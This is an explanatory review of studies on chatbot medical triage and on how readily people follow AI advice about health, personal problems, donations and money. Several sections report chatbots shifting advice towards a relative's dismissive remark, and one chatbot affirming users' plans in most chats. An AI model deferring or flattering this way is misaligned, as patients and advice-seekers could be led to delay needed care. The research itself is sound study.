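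Three physicians, all authors of the study, separately used clinical guidelines to decide the right letter for each description. They agreed almost completely (0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). They accepted only one answer for half of the descriptions, called clear cases, and two neighbouring answers for the other half, called edge cases. A swollen calf after a long flight, which could mean a blood clot, was an edge case because either seeing a doctor within 48 hours or going to the emergency room was acceptable.

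In the clear cases that needed emergency care, ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency in 33 of 64 answers (52%), each time advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. But the 64 answers concerned only two patients, one with an asthma attack and one with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Of the 33 errors, 28 involved the asthma patient, who had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. The chatbot repeatedly treated this patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

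After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the team tested four textbook ones on 27 January: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health advised the emergency room in all 128 answers. Across all six illnesses, it rated the urgency too low in 17% of answers. That figure would change again with a different choice of illnesses.

ChatGPT Health also sent people to the doctor unnecessarily. When the right answer was to stay at home, 65% of its answers were too urgent, rising to 95% when it had no measurements, which few families have. Its stated confidence didn't help identify wrong answers, averaging 79% when it chose correctly and 76% when it didn't.

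Details irrelevant to the danger could change how ChatGPT Health responded. When one patient mentioned suicidal thoughts, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 answers if the message gave only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 if it also included normal laboratory results.

### When family or friends say it's nothing

A relative's opinion is another detail of this kind, and it had a measurable effect in the edge cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared answers with and without the remark:

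| Cases | What the team counted | Without the remark | With the remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge cases | Answer differed from the chatbot's baseline answer to the same case | 8 of 240 (3.3%) | 32 of 240 (13.3%) |
| Clear cases needing a doctor within 48 hours or sooner | Answer was too low | 20 of 112 (17.9%) | 15 of 112 (13.4%) |

The remark made a changed answer four times as common in the edge cases. The team reports an odds ratio of 11.7, with a margin of error from 3.7 to 36.6. The odds ratio from the raw counts is about 4.5, and theirs is higher because it compares answers about the same case. Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?*, a briefing for health executives, described the chatbot as "almost 12 times more likely to downplay symptoms". That is wrong because an odds ratio doesn't measure how many times more likely something is, and because the count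 includes changes in both directions.

Of the 40 changed answers, 21 moved towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care. So with the remark, between 13 and 21 of the 240 answers became less urgent and between 11 and 19 became more urgent. Without it, at most 8 moved in either direction. The remark therefore made ChatGPT Health advise less urgent care more often, in roughly 5% to 9% of edge-case answers. It also made the chatbot advise more urgent care more often, and the average urgency may hardly have changed.

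It is unclear why ChatGPT Health would become more cautious after hearing that a friend wasn't worried. One reviewer described the added remarks as "false reassurance/alarm", so some of the fictional relatives may have been worried rather than dismissive, although the team's abstract mentions only those who minimised symptoms. All 32 changes could also have come from as few as four patient descriptions, because each edge case had eight variants with the remark.

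Only 3 of the 480 edge-case answers fell below the least urgent level the physicians considered safe. In the clear cases, the chatbot rated urgency too low slightly less often when the relative's remark was included, a difference that chance could explain. Ramaswamy and colleagues think a relative's opinion can have little effect when symptoms are strong but a large effect in borderline cases. That is plausible, but the asthma patient is a poor test of it because the chatbot already rated that emergency too low in nearly nine answers out of ten, so reassurance could hardly have made the ratings worse.

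All the patients were adults, so the effect on advice about a feverish toddler is unknown. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) lists children's care among the subjects the team plans to study next.

### Counting one opinion twice

Families ask for a second opinion because a second adviser may notice what the first one missed. This works only if the second adviser judges the symptoms rather than the first adviser's view of them. When a chatbot defers to a relative, the patient gets the relative's view twice, once from the relative and once from the chatbot.

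Suppose a woman comes home from a long flight with a swollen calf. On her own, she would wait 12 hours and see a doctor in the morning. Her husband is sure it's cramp and would wait 48 hours. A chatbot told only her symptoms would send her to hospital at once, a wait of 0 hours. If she gives the three views equal weight, she waits 20 hours.

Now suppose she mentions her husband's theory and the chatbot instead advises seeing a doctor within 24 hours. The average of 12, 48 and 24 is 28 hours. She thinks her husband's view has a third of the weight, but it has half, because the chatbot's advice moved halfway towards his and so added another sixth. She may also feel surer than before, since two of her advisers now agree that it can wait.

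The numbers above are invented. In the test, 208 of ChatGPT Health's 240 edge-case answers stayed the same despite the remark. When its advice became more cautious after the remark, it went against the relative's view. But she can't tell from one reply whether the remark changed the advice, or in which direction, because she doesn't see what the chatbot would have advised without it.

Relatives sometimes know things that should change the advice. If the husband has noticed that his wife can't put weight on the leg, that should affect what a nurse or a chatbot recommends. His remark that "it's only cramp" adds no fact about the leg. If the remark sways the chatbot, the effect is close to sycophancy, except that the chatbot is agreeing with someone outside the conversation. The simplest precaution is to describe the symptoms first and mention the husband's theory afterwards, if at all. That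 should work unless the chatbot has saved the theory from an earlier conversation.

The problem gets worse if the relative's opinion itself came from a chatbot, as the grandmother's teething theory may have. The toddler's father could repeat it to his own chatbot, get partial agreement, and believe he had consulted two independent sources.

### Did the answer format cause the failures?

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, objected that the test resembled an exam more than a conversation. It used labelled fields, barred the chatbot from asking questions and required it to answer with a letter, none of which patients do.

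In their first experiment, they gave five models a description of an asthma attack that called for emergency care. When the models had to choose a lettered answer, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency room in 4 of 25 attempts and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When the two models could answer in their own words, both advised emergency care all 25 times. Two Claude models, made by Anthropic, advised it every time in both formats. Across 17 scenarios, which AI models had written under a doctor's direction, accuracy was 64% in the exam format and 70% when the models received patient-style messages and could reply freely.

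The team then ran a second experiment using the Mount Sinai cases themselves, and the result reversed. Six models were right 82% of the time with the original wording and format, and 79% when they answered patient-style messages freely. Fraile Navarro and colleagues accordingly narrowed their title and conclusions, and they say that their earlier claim that natural conversation rescues triage doesn't hold in general. These are the results for the four descriptions behind the 52% figure, the asthma and diabetes patients with and without measurements:

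| How the models received and answered the question | Rated below emergency |
|---|---|
| Original wording, original answer format | 17% |
| Original wording, free reply | 35% |
| Patient-style wording, free reply | 50% |
| Patient-style wording, one letter | 21% |

Scoring a free-text reply by letter can make it look worse than it is. Two AI models gave each reply a letter for how soon the patient should get care, and every reply they marked down got the letter for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Those replies typically gave more urgent advice than that, telling the patient to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency room if certain signs appeared. Across all the cases, 60% of free-text replies made the advice depend on something the model didn't know yet, and 37% asked the patient a question, which a real patient could have answered.

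A doctor who checked 23 of the free replies rated 20 safe and disagreed that the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency room. This was one doctor's opinion against three, but the disagreement matters because most of the failures involved that patient.

OpenAI made a similar complaint. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios", and the company told reporters that it had designed the product for follow-up questions, not single replies. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, replied that people will use the tool this way whatever the company intends, so somebody has to find out where it fails. On its help page *Health in ChatGPT*, OpenAI tells users to seek immediate professional help in an emergency, but this doesn't help an asthma patient who is asking the chatbot whether they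 are having one.

The 52% is therefore not a good estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, because it depends too much on one patient and on the form of the answer. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues (2026) rescored ChatGPT Health's answers to 78 descriptions from the same project, without remarks or other variations. They found that 85% were correct and 5% recommended care that was not urgent enough. ChatGPT Health did better than four small open models, though that is not a demanding comparison.

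But Fraile Navarro and colleagues haven't shown what their original title claimed, that format alone was to blame. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health, because it wasn't available in Australia. In every format they tried on the Mount Sinai cases, the models they tested usually rated the asthma patient without measurements below emergency. Doctors disagree about whether that rating was a mistake.

### The relative's remark in other models

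The finding about relatives holds up better in this dispute than the headline figure does. In their first experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues also gave two models all 16 variants of the asthma and diabetes cases without measurements, in the original wording. Claude Opus 4.6 advised the emergency room in 13 of 16 answers when nobody had played down the symptoms, but in only 3 of 16 when somebody had. GPT-5.2 advised it in all 32 answers, with or without such a remark.

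The effect also occurs outside ChatGPT Health, though not universally. In Claude Opus it was far larger than any in the Mount Sinai results, and it appeared even in clear emergencies, which Ramaswamy and colleagues had thought resistant to it. The evidence is thin because it comes from one model, two fictional patients and one answer to each variant, but a drop from 13 to 3 is hard to attribute to chance.

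Both teams measured the effect only when the chatbot had to answer with a letter and could not ask questions. The second experiment also collected free replies, but only to versions of the cases without a relative's remark. In an ordinary conversation, a chatbot might ask when the calf began to swell and give the husband's theory less weight after hearing the answer, or it might agree with him in more detail. The products have also changed. OpenAI opened the health feature to American adults in general in July 2026, six months after the test.

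Both studies used fictional cases and no real patients, so nobody had to read an answer and decide whether to go to hospital. They can show that a relative's remark sometimes changes a chatbot's advice, but it is an inference that a woman with a blood clot would wait longer as a result. That inference assumes she gives the chatbot's advice some weight of its own, which neither team measured.

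## Whether people act on a chatbot's advice: two experiments

Most studies of chatbot advice measure only ratings, intentions or answers about a fictional patient. Researchers would have to find out what the woman with the swollen calf did next to know whether a chatbot's reply made her wait longer. Two experiments came closer to measuring what people do, and their results seem to contradict each other. In the first, most people said weeks later that they had followed a chatbot's advice about their own lives. In the second, people split prize money with a charity, and talking to a chatbot first made no detectable difference to how much they gave.

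### A conversation about a real problem

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In July 2025 the researchers recruited 2,302 adults through Prolific, in proportions that broadly matched the UK census. Each person chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered 16 questions about it, such as whether they often had difficulty sleeping or had a difficult relationship with their parents, partner or children. They then spent 20 minutes discussing an issue of their own with GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, about 95% reported whether they had followed the advice.

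The team randomly assigned people to nine groups. In eight of them, the chatbot helped with the personal problem, and the team varied how much its instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for specific and practical advice, and whether they included personal data about the user. The ninth group, the control, talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest.

At the follow-up, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies.

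The advice was mostly harmless. A second AI model screened every reply, and the system replaced any reply that this model flagged. The researchers later reviewed the flagged replies and judged 0.09% of everything GPT-4o had written to be potentially harmful. Without the screening, 22 of the 2,302 people would have seen at least one such reply. Because hardly anyone had bad advice to follow, the trial can't measure overreliance, only how often people say they acted on advice that was probably reasonable.

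### Why the hobby group matters

The hobby group was the control, but it also got advice, so it doesn't show what happens without advice. GPT-4o gave about 0.4 pieces of advice per exchange in those conversations, although nobody had instructed it to. For example, a man who talked about his allotment and then planted the beans GPT-4o suggested could truthfully say that he had followed its advice.

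The 59.5% measures the same thing as the 75.6%, but in conversations where little was at stake and most people had not asked for help. It suggests that almost any friendly conversation with a chatbot would produce a large part of the 75.6%. Some of these people did take up a suggestion. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that others may have misremembered, or said yes because they thought the researchers hoped for it, and the trial can't separate these groups.

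Random assignment supports the smaller claim that discussing a personal problem instead of a hobby raised the share of people who reported following the chatbot's advice by 16 percentage points, with a margin of error from 10 to 22. This increase has more than one possible cause. The chatbot gave more advice in the conversations about personal problems, and its replies were about 100 words longer, so people had more suggestions to choose from. The team also recorded whether people had followed the advice as a yes or a no, so someone who took up one suggestion out of eight could count the same as someone who took up all of them.

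The trial also had no comparison group of people who had a problem but did not use a chatbot. A woman who sleeps badly may already be planning to give up evening coffee when GPT-4o suggests it, so she can follow the advice without the chatbot having influenced her.

The trial had no human adviser either. Luettgau and colleagues write that they saw no sign of the aversion to algorithms found in earlier experiments, but in those experiments aversion meant preferring a person's advice, and participants in this trial were not offered a person's advice. The trial therefore can't show whether a friend would have persuaded more or fewer people than the chatbot did.

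There is some evidence that the answers didn't only reflect politeness or existing plans. People who said straight after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to report doing so later. People were also more likely to report following advice they had found surprising, which is hard to explain if everyone was doing what they had already planned. In Landrum and colleagues' experiment with the fictional nurse, readers found surprising advice less credible. That may be because they were judging advice about a stranger's chest pain, whereas the people who talked to the chatbot wanted a new idea about a problem they had lived with for some time. This is a guess, because neither team varied how surprising the advice was for people's own problems.

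The share of people who said they followed the advice also varied by topic. It was 73.0% for health, 70.5% for relationships and 64.8% for careers. All three figures are below the overall 75.6%, so the team presumably calculated them on a different base. Religious people, younger people and experienced chatbot users were more likely to say they had followed the advice, and the team doesn't know why.

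### What personal data changes

In half of the eight advice groups, GPT-4o received the person's demographic details, questionnaire scores and answers about their problem. This raised the share of people who said they followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, or about one extra person in 24. The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 8 points. The other two instructions had no reliable effect on that share, although asking for specific, practical advice made the replies longer and added more suggestions.

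Personal data didn't increase the amount of advice, so it probably worked by making the advice fit better. For example, a chatbot that knows someone has a bad knee can avoid suggesting a running club. Luettgau and colleagues think their figure may be a lower bound, since their chatbot had only a few personal facts and an ordinary one can remember dozens or hundreds of conversations.

A later experiment gives reason to doubt that people always follow a chatbot's advice more when it has more data about them. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. One version remembered nothing between days, a second received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third received a profile drawn from a long questionnaire. After the first conversation, people using either personalised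 version were less willing to act on the advice than people using the plain one (d = −0.35 with memory and −0.41 with the profile). Willingness rose in all three groups over the week, and the group with the profile partly caught up.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people resist a chatbot that seems to know them before they have got used to it. That may explain the result for the version with a profile, but it can't explain the result for the version with memory, which had nothing to remember on the first day. The only difference that day was its instructions, which told it how to personalise. The wording of those instructions may have put people off, in which case the experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of personal data than it appears.

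Akbulut and colleagues asked people on the same day whether they would act on the advice, while Luettgau and colleagues asked weeks later whether they had. Akbulut and colleagues also ran one small test of behaviour at the end of the week. People listed possible uses for a paperclip, with a promised bonus for valid ones, and could open a list of suggestions from the chatbot, some of which were physically impossible. People who had used a personalised version accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others did (d = 0.05 and 0.07), but those whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of the plausible ones (d = 0.17).

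Together, the two experiments suggest that personal data has a small effect on whether people follow a chatbot's advice, and the direction of that effect may depend on how the chatbot uses the data. For a family, the effect on the quality of the advice probably matters more, but neither experiment tested it. For example, a chatbot that knows a toddler was born ten weeks early may rightly be quicker to send her to a doctor, which would give her father a better reason to follow its advice.

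### Serious problems and lasting benefits

There were only slight signs in the trial that people with serious problems treated a chatbot's advice more cautiously. Luettgau and colleagues measured severity by combining each person's own rating of their problem with an AI model's rating. The share of people who said they had followed the advice was highest for problems of middling severity and lowest for very severe ones, where it was still 62%.

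The researchers also had an AI model judge how consequential the main piece of advice was, how hard it would be to undo and how long it would take. People reported following high-stakes advice in more than 60% of cases, and the stakes made no reliable difference to whether they followed it. The researchers conclude that people don't adjust their reliance to the possible consequences, and that developers should therefore build in safeguards instead of leaving it to users.

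The safeguards may well be a good idea, but the evidence for the first part is weaker than it sounds. The team did not assign people to serious or trivial problems, which would have been ethically difficult, so people who received high-stakes advice may differ from the rest in other ways. The AI model also rated only the most prominent advice in each conversation. Few people can leave a job or a marriage within three weeks of a chat, but if GPT-4o suggested leaving a job and, in passing, updating a CV, a person who only updated the CV could say that they had followed the advice, and the trial would count a high-stakes suggestion as followed.

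In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people answering questions that had right answers asked for AI advice much less often when money depended on the result. This finding is about whether people ask for advice at all, so it doesn't show how they would treat advice on a serious matter once they had it.

Following the advice did not leave people better off than chatting about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about the problem. By the follow-up, the difference had gone and well-being in both groups was roughly back to its starting level. People who said they had followed the advice rated it about one point out of five more helpful than those who hadn't, but the gap was the same for advice about hobbies.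 This would be expected if people who are ready to make changes both follow advice and feel better, whatever the advice is.

The trial didn't find lasting harm either. Between 6% and 8% of people in each group developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, and the rates were similar whether they had discussed a problem or a pastime. But each person in this general sample had only one conversation, with a safety filter that ordinary chatbots lack. The results therefore don't show whether it is safe for a relative in distress to talk to a chatbot every night.

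### Splitting £97 with a charity

In the second experiment, the researchers observed a decision instead of relying on people's reports. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides mosquito nets. The money was real, and the researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. Some people first discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, while others decided without a discussion. Everyone with an adviser named a provisional amount before the chat. The final sample of 572 people included the human advisers, so only about 420 people made the decision.

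| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Another participant | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.8 | £28.3 | £30.4 |
| Adviser's trustworthiness (1 to 7) | 5.64 | 4.35 | |
| Adviser's rationality (1 to 7) | 5.82 | 4.45 | |
| Adviser affirmed the person's plan | 87% | 47% | |
| Adviser named an amount | 63.9% | 33.3% | |
| Average amount named | £36.7 | £35.9 | |
| Words written by the adviser | 525 | 64.5 | |

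People rated the chatbot as more trustworthy (d = 0.92) and more rational (d = 0.98) than the human adviser, and its advice as more convincing (d = 0.91) and of higher quality (d = 0.89). These differences are large, and much larger than those in the blind ratings of medical answers. People also said the chatbot had changed their minds somewhat more than the human adviser had (d = 0.27).

The donations don't support this. Average donations differed by £2.50 between the two kinds of adviser, with a standard deviation of about £24, so Cohen's d is only about 0.1. None of the differences between the three groups was statistically significant. People's provisional amounts accounted for roughly two-thirds of the variation in their final donations.

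The paper's title says that neither kind of advice "changes incentivised behaviour", which is stronger than the evidence. People who talked to the chatbot gave £4.60 less on average than people who talked to nobody, but with this many participants, the true difference could be anything from about £10 less to £1 more. Maier and colleagues also calculated that, for the chatbot against no adviser, the data fit "no difference" only 2.4 times better than "some difference", which they call weak evidence. For the chatbot against the human adviser, "no difference" fit 5.2 times better. So it is fairly unlikely that the two advisers had very different effects, but a chatbot may still make people a little less generous than having no adviser.

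Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. During the chat, four people lowered their donation by more than £50 and one raised it by more than £50. Most people changed theirs by far less.

### Strangers who wrote 64 words

The human advisers were a weak comparison. They were other paid participants who had received only brief instructions and knew nothing about the person asking. They wrote 64.5 words on average in a conversation of about five minutes, while the chatbot wrote eight times as much in four minutes. The chatbot was also more likely to give facts about the charity, and its odds of giving reasons for its recommendation were about ten times as high. The large gap in trust is therefore between a fluent, well-informed chatbot and a stranger who may have wanted to finish the task.

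Disbelief also weakened the comparison. The researchers truthfully told everyone whom they would be talking to, but only 64% of the people with a human adviser believed they had talked to a human. When the researchers repeated the analysis with only the people who believed what they were told, donations still did not differ and the chatbot still scored much higher on trust and quality, so the disbelief can't explain the main results.

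A relative would have been a very different adviser. A sister might know that her brother is behind on his rent, or that he gave £50 to the same charity last month, and he might care what she thinks of him. She could be less polished than a chatbot and still have more influence on what he gives. The experiment can't show whether she would, so it doesn't show that families trust chatbots more than they trust each other.

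### Following advice without changing a decision

The two experiments contradict each other partly because the first measured whether people followed advice, while the second measured whether the advice changed their decisions. Suppose a man plans to give £25 and asks ChatGPT-5.5 whether that seems reasonable. It replies that £25 is generous and explains how many nets it would buy, and he gives £25. If a researcher from the first trial rang him three weeks later, he could truthfully say that he had followed the advice. The second experiment would count his decision as unchanged.

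He followed the advice without relying on it, since it changed nothing. The formula for the weight of advice can't give him a score, because his first answer, the advice and his final answer are all the same, which makes the result zero divided by zero. The 75.6% in the first trial must include an unknown number of people like him, and the high rate of agreement in the second suggests that the number could be large. ChatGPT-5.5 openly or implicitly affirmed what the person was doing in 87% of its chats and never challenged anyone outright. The human advisers challenged people outright in 3% of theirs.

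The chatbot's agreeableness also explains why both advisers recommended nearly the same amount. When Maier and colleagues asked the model to decide on the donation without a conversation, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it recommended an average of £36.7. They conclude that it adapted to the person it was talking to. The human advisers averaged £35.9 because they were the same sort of people as those they advised. Because the recommendations were so similar, even people who copied their adviser exactly would have given about the same in both groups.

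*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 400 South Korean employees who had workplace pensions. Each person divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven investments, saw a recommendation from an AI system and could then revise the split. A bonus depended on how the chosen investments performed in a simulation. To test whether the advice changed decisions, the researchers randomly showed half the participants a risky recommendation and the other half a cautious one. The gap between the two groups' final choices was about 37% of the gap between the two recommendations, and 81% of people revised their first answer.

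That is close to the average weight of about a third that people gave to advice in experiments before chatbots. People therefore move towards a chatbot's advice when it differs from their own view and a bonus depends on their answer. Choi and colleagues did not include a human adviser, so we can't tell from their result whether a financial planner would have influenced people more. Their participants ended up with different levels of risk but not with detectably better returns for the risk they took, so advice can influence people substantially without doing them much good.

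The kind of decision probably matters too. Few people know much about investment products, so a recommendation gives them something to go on. Most people already have a view on how much to give to charity, which depends on their generosity and circumstances, and a chatbot has no special knowledge of the question. The personal problems in the first trial fall somewhere between the two. People know their own marriages better than GPT-4o does, but many had presumably run out of ideas, and they had 20 minutes of suggestions to draw on instead of four.

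Good reasons may raise people's ratings of advice more than they change decisions. In the pension experiment, adding a short explanation to the recommendation had no detectable effect on how far people moved towards it. In Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, a chatbot that gave good reasons for its moral recommendation was no more persuasive than one that gave none, although absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. In the donation experiment, the chatbot's facts and arguments were probably part of why people rated its advice so highly. A family may therefore think a long, well-argued reply is far better than a short one and still do what they had already decided.

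Low trust doesn't reliably stop people from following advice either. In the cybersecurity study *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), one chatbot gave bad advice, such as turning off a computer's screen lock. Five people rated their trust in the chatbot as low and did not follow its advice, but four others rated their trust as very low and completed the task anyway. People completed 16 of the 30 tasks using incorrect advice. The numbers are tiny, and somebody else had set the tasks, which involved a computer policy the participants had little reason to care about.

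## Money advice from a chatbot, a financial planner and an online forum

Pollsters rarely ask about relatives in health surveys but usually do in surveys about money, where relatives rank near the top. Gallup ran the most detailed recent poll with Edward Jones, which sells financial advice and so has an interest in the subject. In March and April 2026, it surveyed 5,075 American adults aged 21 and over from a panel meant to represent the country (The Commercial Record, 2026). Kemp, in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, reports that three-quarters of them had sought financial guidance in the past year. Of those, 73% did their own research online, 35% asked family, 32% asked a professional adviser, 23% asked friends and 18% used an AI tool such as ChatGPT or Claude.

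These percentages leave out the quarter of adults who sought no guidance. Among all adults, about 26% asked family, 24% asked an adviser and 14% asked an AI tool.

Whom people ask for money advice depends partly on how their finances are going. Gallup sorted people by how well their money supported the life they wanted. Among those who sought guidance, 43% of the "financially stressed" asked family and 14% asked an adviser, compared with 19% and 60% of the "financially fulfilled". AI use varied much less, at 21% of the stressed group and 15% of the fulfilled group.

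People rank these sources differently by confidence than by use. Among all American adults, 79% had at least some confidence in financial advisers' expertise, and majorities had some confidence in family and friends. No more than three in ten had any confidence in AI, and only 3% had a great deal. People who have used AI for money questions may well trust it more than adults overall do, as is the case with health questions.

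### From 18% to 51%

J.D. Power, an American market research company, reported a much higher figure for AI use in *As More U.S. Consumers Struggle with Rising Prices*. It surveyed 4,000 consumers in July 2025, and 51% had used AI for financial advice or information in the past three months. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) cite this as evidence that around half of American adults ask AI about money, which they say might already be more than consult a human adviser. Their university's press office repeated the claim in the title of MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026). Growth in AI use can't explain why 51% is so far above Gallup's 18%, because the J.D. Power survey is older.

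Part of the gap comes from how the questions were worded. J.D. Power asked about "advice or information", so someone who asked ChatGPT what a credit score was would count. Of the 51%, 31 points were people who had tried it "a couple of times". Gallup asked about guidance, and someone who looks up a definition may not think of that as guidance.

The rest of the gap probably comes from who answered. *How Consumers Are Leveraging AI in Financial Services* (J.D. Power, 2025), a set of slides on the same survey, reports that only 51% of consumers used AI tools to find information or answer questions. But only 9% answered "never" when asked how often they used AI for shopping, so J.D. Power must have put that question to AI users only. It probably did the same with the money question, because otherwise practically every AI user in the sample would have asked about money within three months. In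 that case, the true share is 51% of 51%, or about 26% of consumers. This is an inference, since the slides don't state who was asked the money question.

Two months later, J.D. Power asked consumers whom they typically went to for financial advice, and the figure for AI fell to 14%, the same as Gallup's when calculated for all adults. The wording of the question also affects the figures for human advisers. The table adds a 2025 Gallup poll reported by ThinkAdvisor (2025) and a February 2026 J.D. Power survey by White (2026).

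| Poll | What it counted | Family or friends | Professional adviser | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkAdvisor, 2025 | Whom adults turn to or work with | 43% | 41% | |
| J.D. Power, July 2025 | AI use in the past three months | | | 51%, probably of AI users |
| J.D. Power, September 2025 | Whom consumers typically ask | 48% | 26% | 14% |
| White, February 2026 | Whom consumers ask | 54% | | |
| Kemp, March–April 2026 | Guidance in the past year, as a share of all adults | Family 26%, friends 17% | 24% | 14% |

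By the best estimate, about a quarter of Americans in 2025 had recently asked an AI tool about money, but only about one in seven treats AI as a source of guidance. On these figures, more people consult a human adviser than an AI tool.

### One decision in three styles

Kapadia and colleagues compared how people judge advice from an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online forum. Their two papers on the experiment analyse the same 285 American adults, so agreement between them is not a replication. The forum is the closest the experiment comes to a friend or relative, though its members are strangers.

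The team wrote eight short scenarios, each about a named person facing a decision. They covered sharing a home or renting alone, paying off a credit card or buying a laptop, travel insurance, investing a bonus or keeping it for emergencies, graduate school, repaying expensive debt, long-term investing, and holding too much in one company's shares. GPT-5.3 Instant, an OpenAI model, drafted a neutral reply to each, and a researcher checked it. The team then rewrote each reply by hand in two styles, a planner's and a forum member's, keeping the facts, figures, recommendation and main reasoning.

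The texts below are invented but follow the team's rules for each style. Maya owes $1,200 on a credit card at 24% interest and has $900 to spend. Her old laptop still works, but she wants a new one.

| Style | Advice to Maya |
|---|---|
| AI assistant | The card balance costs about $24 a month in interest. A payment of $900 would reduce this to about $6. If the current laptop still works, repaying the card is the lower-cost option. If it fails, a replacement may be justified. |
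| Financial planner | I'd start with the $24 a month your card is costing you. Put the $900 towards it and that drops to about $6. The trade-off is a few more months with the old laptop. Unless it fails, clear expensive debt before buying something that can wait. |
| Forum member | Been there. I bought the shiny laptop and was still paying for it a year later. You're burning $24 a month on that card! Throw the $900 at it, get it down to 6 bucks, and only buy a new one if the old one dies. |

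All three tell Maya to pay off the card, but the forum member also tells her what happened to somebody who didn't. Three people who didn't know the intended styles checked the team's real texts and agreed that the facts and recommendations matched within every scenario. They also flagged possibly important additions in five of the eight scenarios, mostly in the forum versions.

Each participant read four scenarios, each with one piece of advice, and rated the advice from 1 to 7 on ten measures. The table gives the effect size d for each comparison. A positive d means the planner or forum style scored higher than the AI style. Lower scores are better for the two ratings about harm and misunderstanding, so a negative d there favours the planner or forum. An asterisk marks a difference that chance could easily explain.

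| Rating | Planner against AI, all readers | Planner against AI, no labels | Forum against AI, all readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to read | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Clear reasoning | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Fits the person's situation | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.15* |
| Acknowledges risks | −0.10* | 0.01* | −0.17 |
| Could put the person at financial risk | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.04* |
| Easy to misunderstand | −0.30 | −0.32 | −0.26 |
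| High quality overall | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.02* |
| Source seems knowledgeable | 0.20 | 0.17* | −0.19 |
| Would trust it | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.10* without labels, 0.05* overall |
| Would feel comfortable following it | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.07* |

Readers rated planner-style advice above AI-style advice on nine of ten measures overall, and on eight of ten when they saw no label. The differences were small to medium. On trust, planner-style advice scored about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale. Readers found forum advice the easiest to read but its source the least knowledgeable, and they trusted it about as much as the AI-style advice. People may see a relative's advice similarly, as clear and friendly but not very expert, although nobody in the experiment read advice from a person they knew.

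Participants then saw all three versions of a fifth scenario side by side, and 47.4% ranked the planner's first, 29.1% the forum's and 23.5% the AI's. Only 7% said the stated source had influenced their ranking. People don't always know what influenced them, but the planner's version was equally popular among those who saw no source label.

This seems to contradict the medical comparisons, in which people who read unlabelled answers tended to rate the chatbot's above the doctors'. But those doctors were often typing hurried replies to strangers, while Kapadia and colleagues gave each style the same substance and a similar length. They also removed some of what makes chatbots appealing. Their AI style could not include emotional validation, and the texts had no contractions. When they compared their texts with 72 real ones on the same topics, the real AI replies scored 0.53 for formality,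 against 0.82 for the constructed AI replies and 0.73 for the real professionals' texts.

The experiment gives good evidence that people prefer money advice in a measured, professional style to the same advice in an impersonal, analytical style. It gives weaker evidence that they prefer a planner's writing to a chatbot's, because no planner wrote the planner texts and anyone can ask a chatbot to write like a planner.

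### What the labels changed

The team randomly assigned 100 participants to see true labels, 92 to see none and 93 to see false ones. AI advice with a planner's or forum's label scored higher than the same advice without a label, by d = 0.42 both for fitting the person's situation and for overall quality. This difference does not by itself show that readers mark advice down when they know that an AI wrote it, because the lower-scoring advice had no label.

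The results for true labels point to a different explanation. AI advice gained almost as much on fit under its own label (d = 0.40) as it did under a false one. Its gain on quality was 0.31, which was not significant, but the difference between 0.31 and 0.42 is far too small to matter with groups of this size. Compared with no label, a label helped the AI text about equally whether it was true or false. Perhaps readers are uneasy about advice with no stated source, or the 92 people who saw no labels may have rated the AI texts slightly lower by chance.

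True labels otherwise changed little. AI advice gained significantly from a true label on only one of the ten ratings, fit, and the planner's lead over the AI did not change reliably on any of them. The team also ran 40 tests of whether labels affected some styles more than others. Two were significant, which is the number expected by chance.

In one paper, Kapadia and colleagues suggest that an AI label makes readers more critical, because differences between styles were clearest with that label. This is best treated as a guess, because in their other paper they tested directly whether the effect of style depended on the label and found no sign that it did.

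A planner's label did help in one respect, making the source seem more knowledgeable than no label did, by about 0.23 standard deviations across all three styles. A doctor's label had close to the same effect on medical advice. A forum member could probably gain a little credibility by claiming to be a planner.

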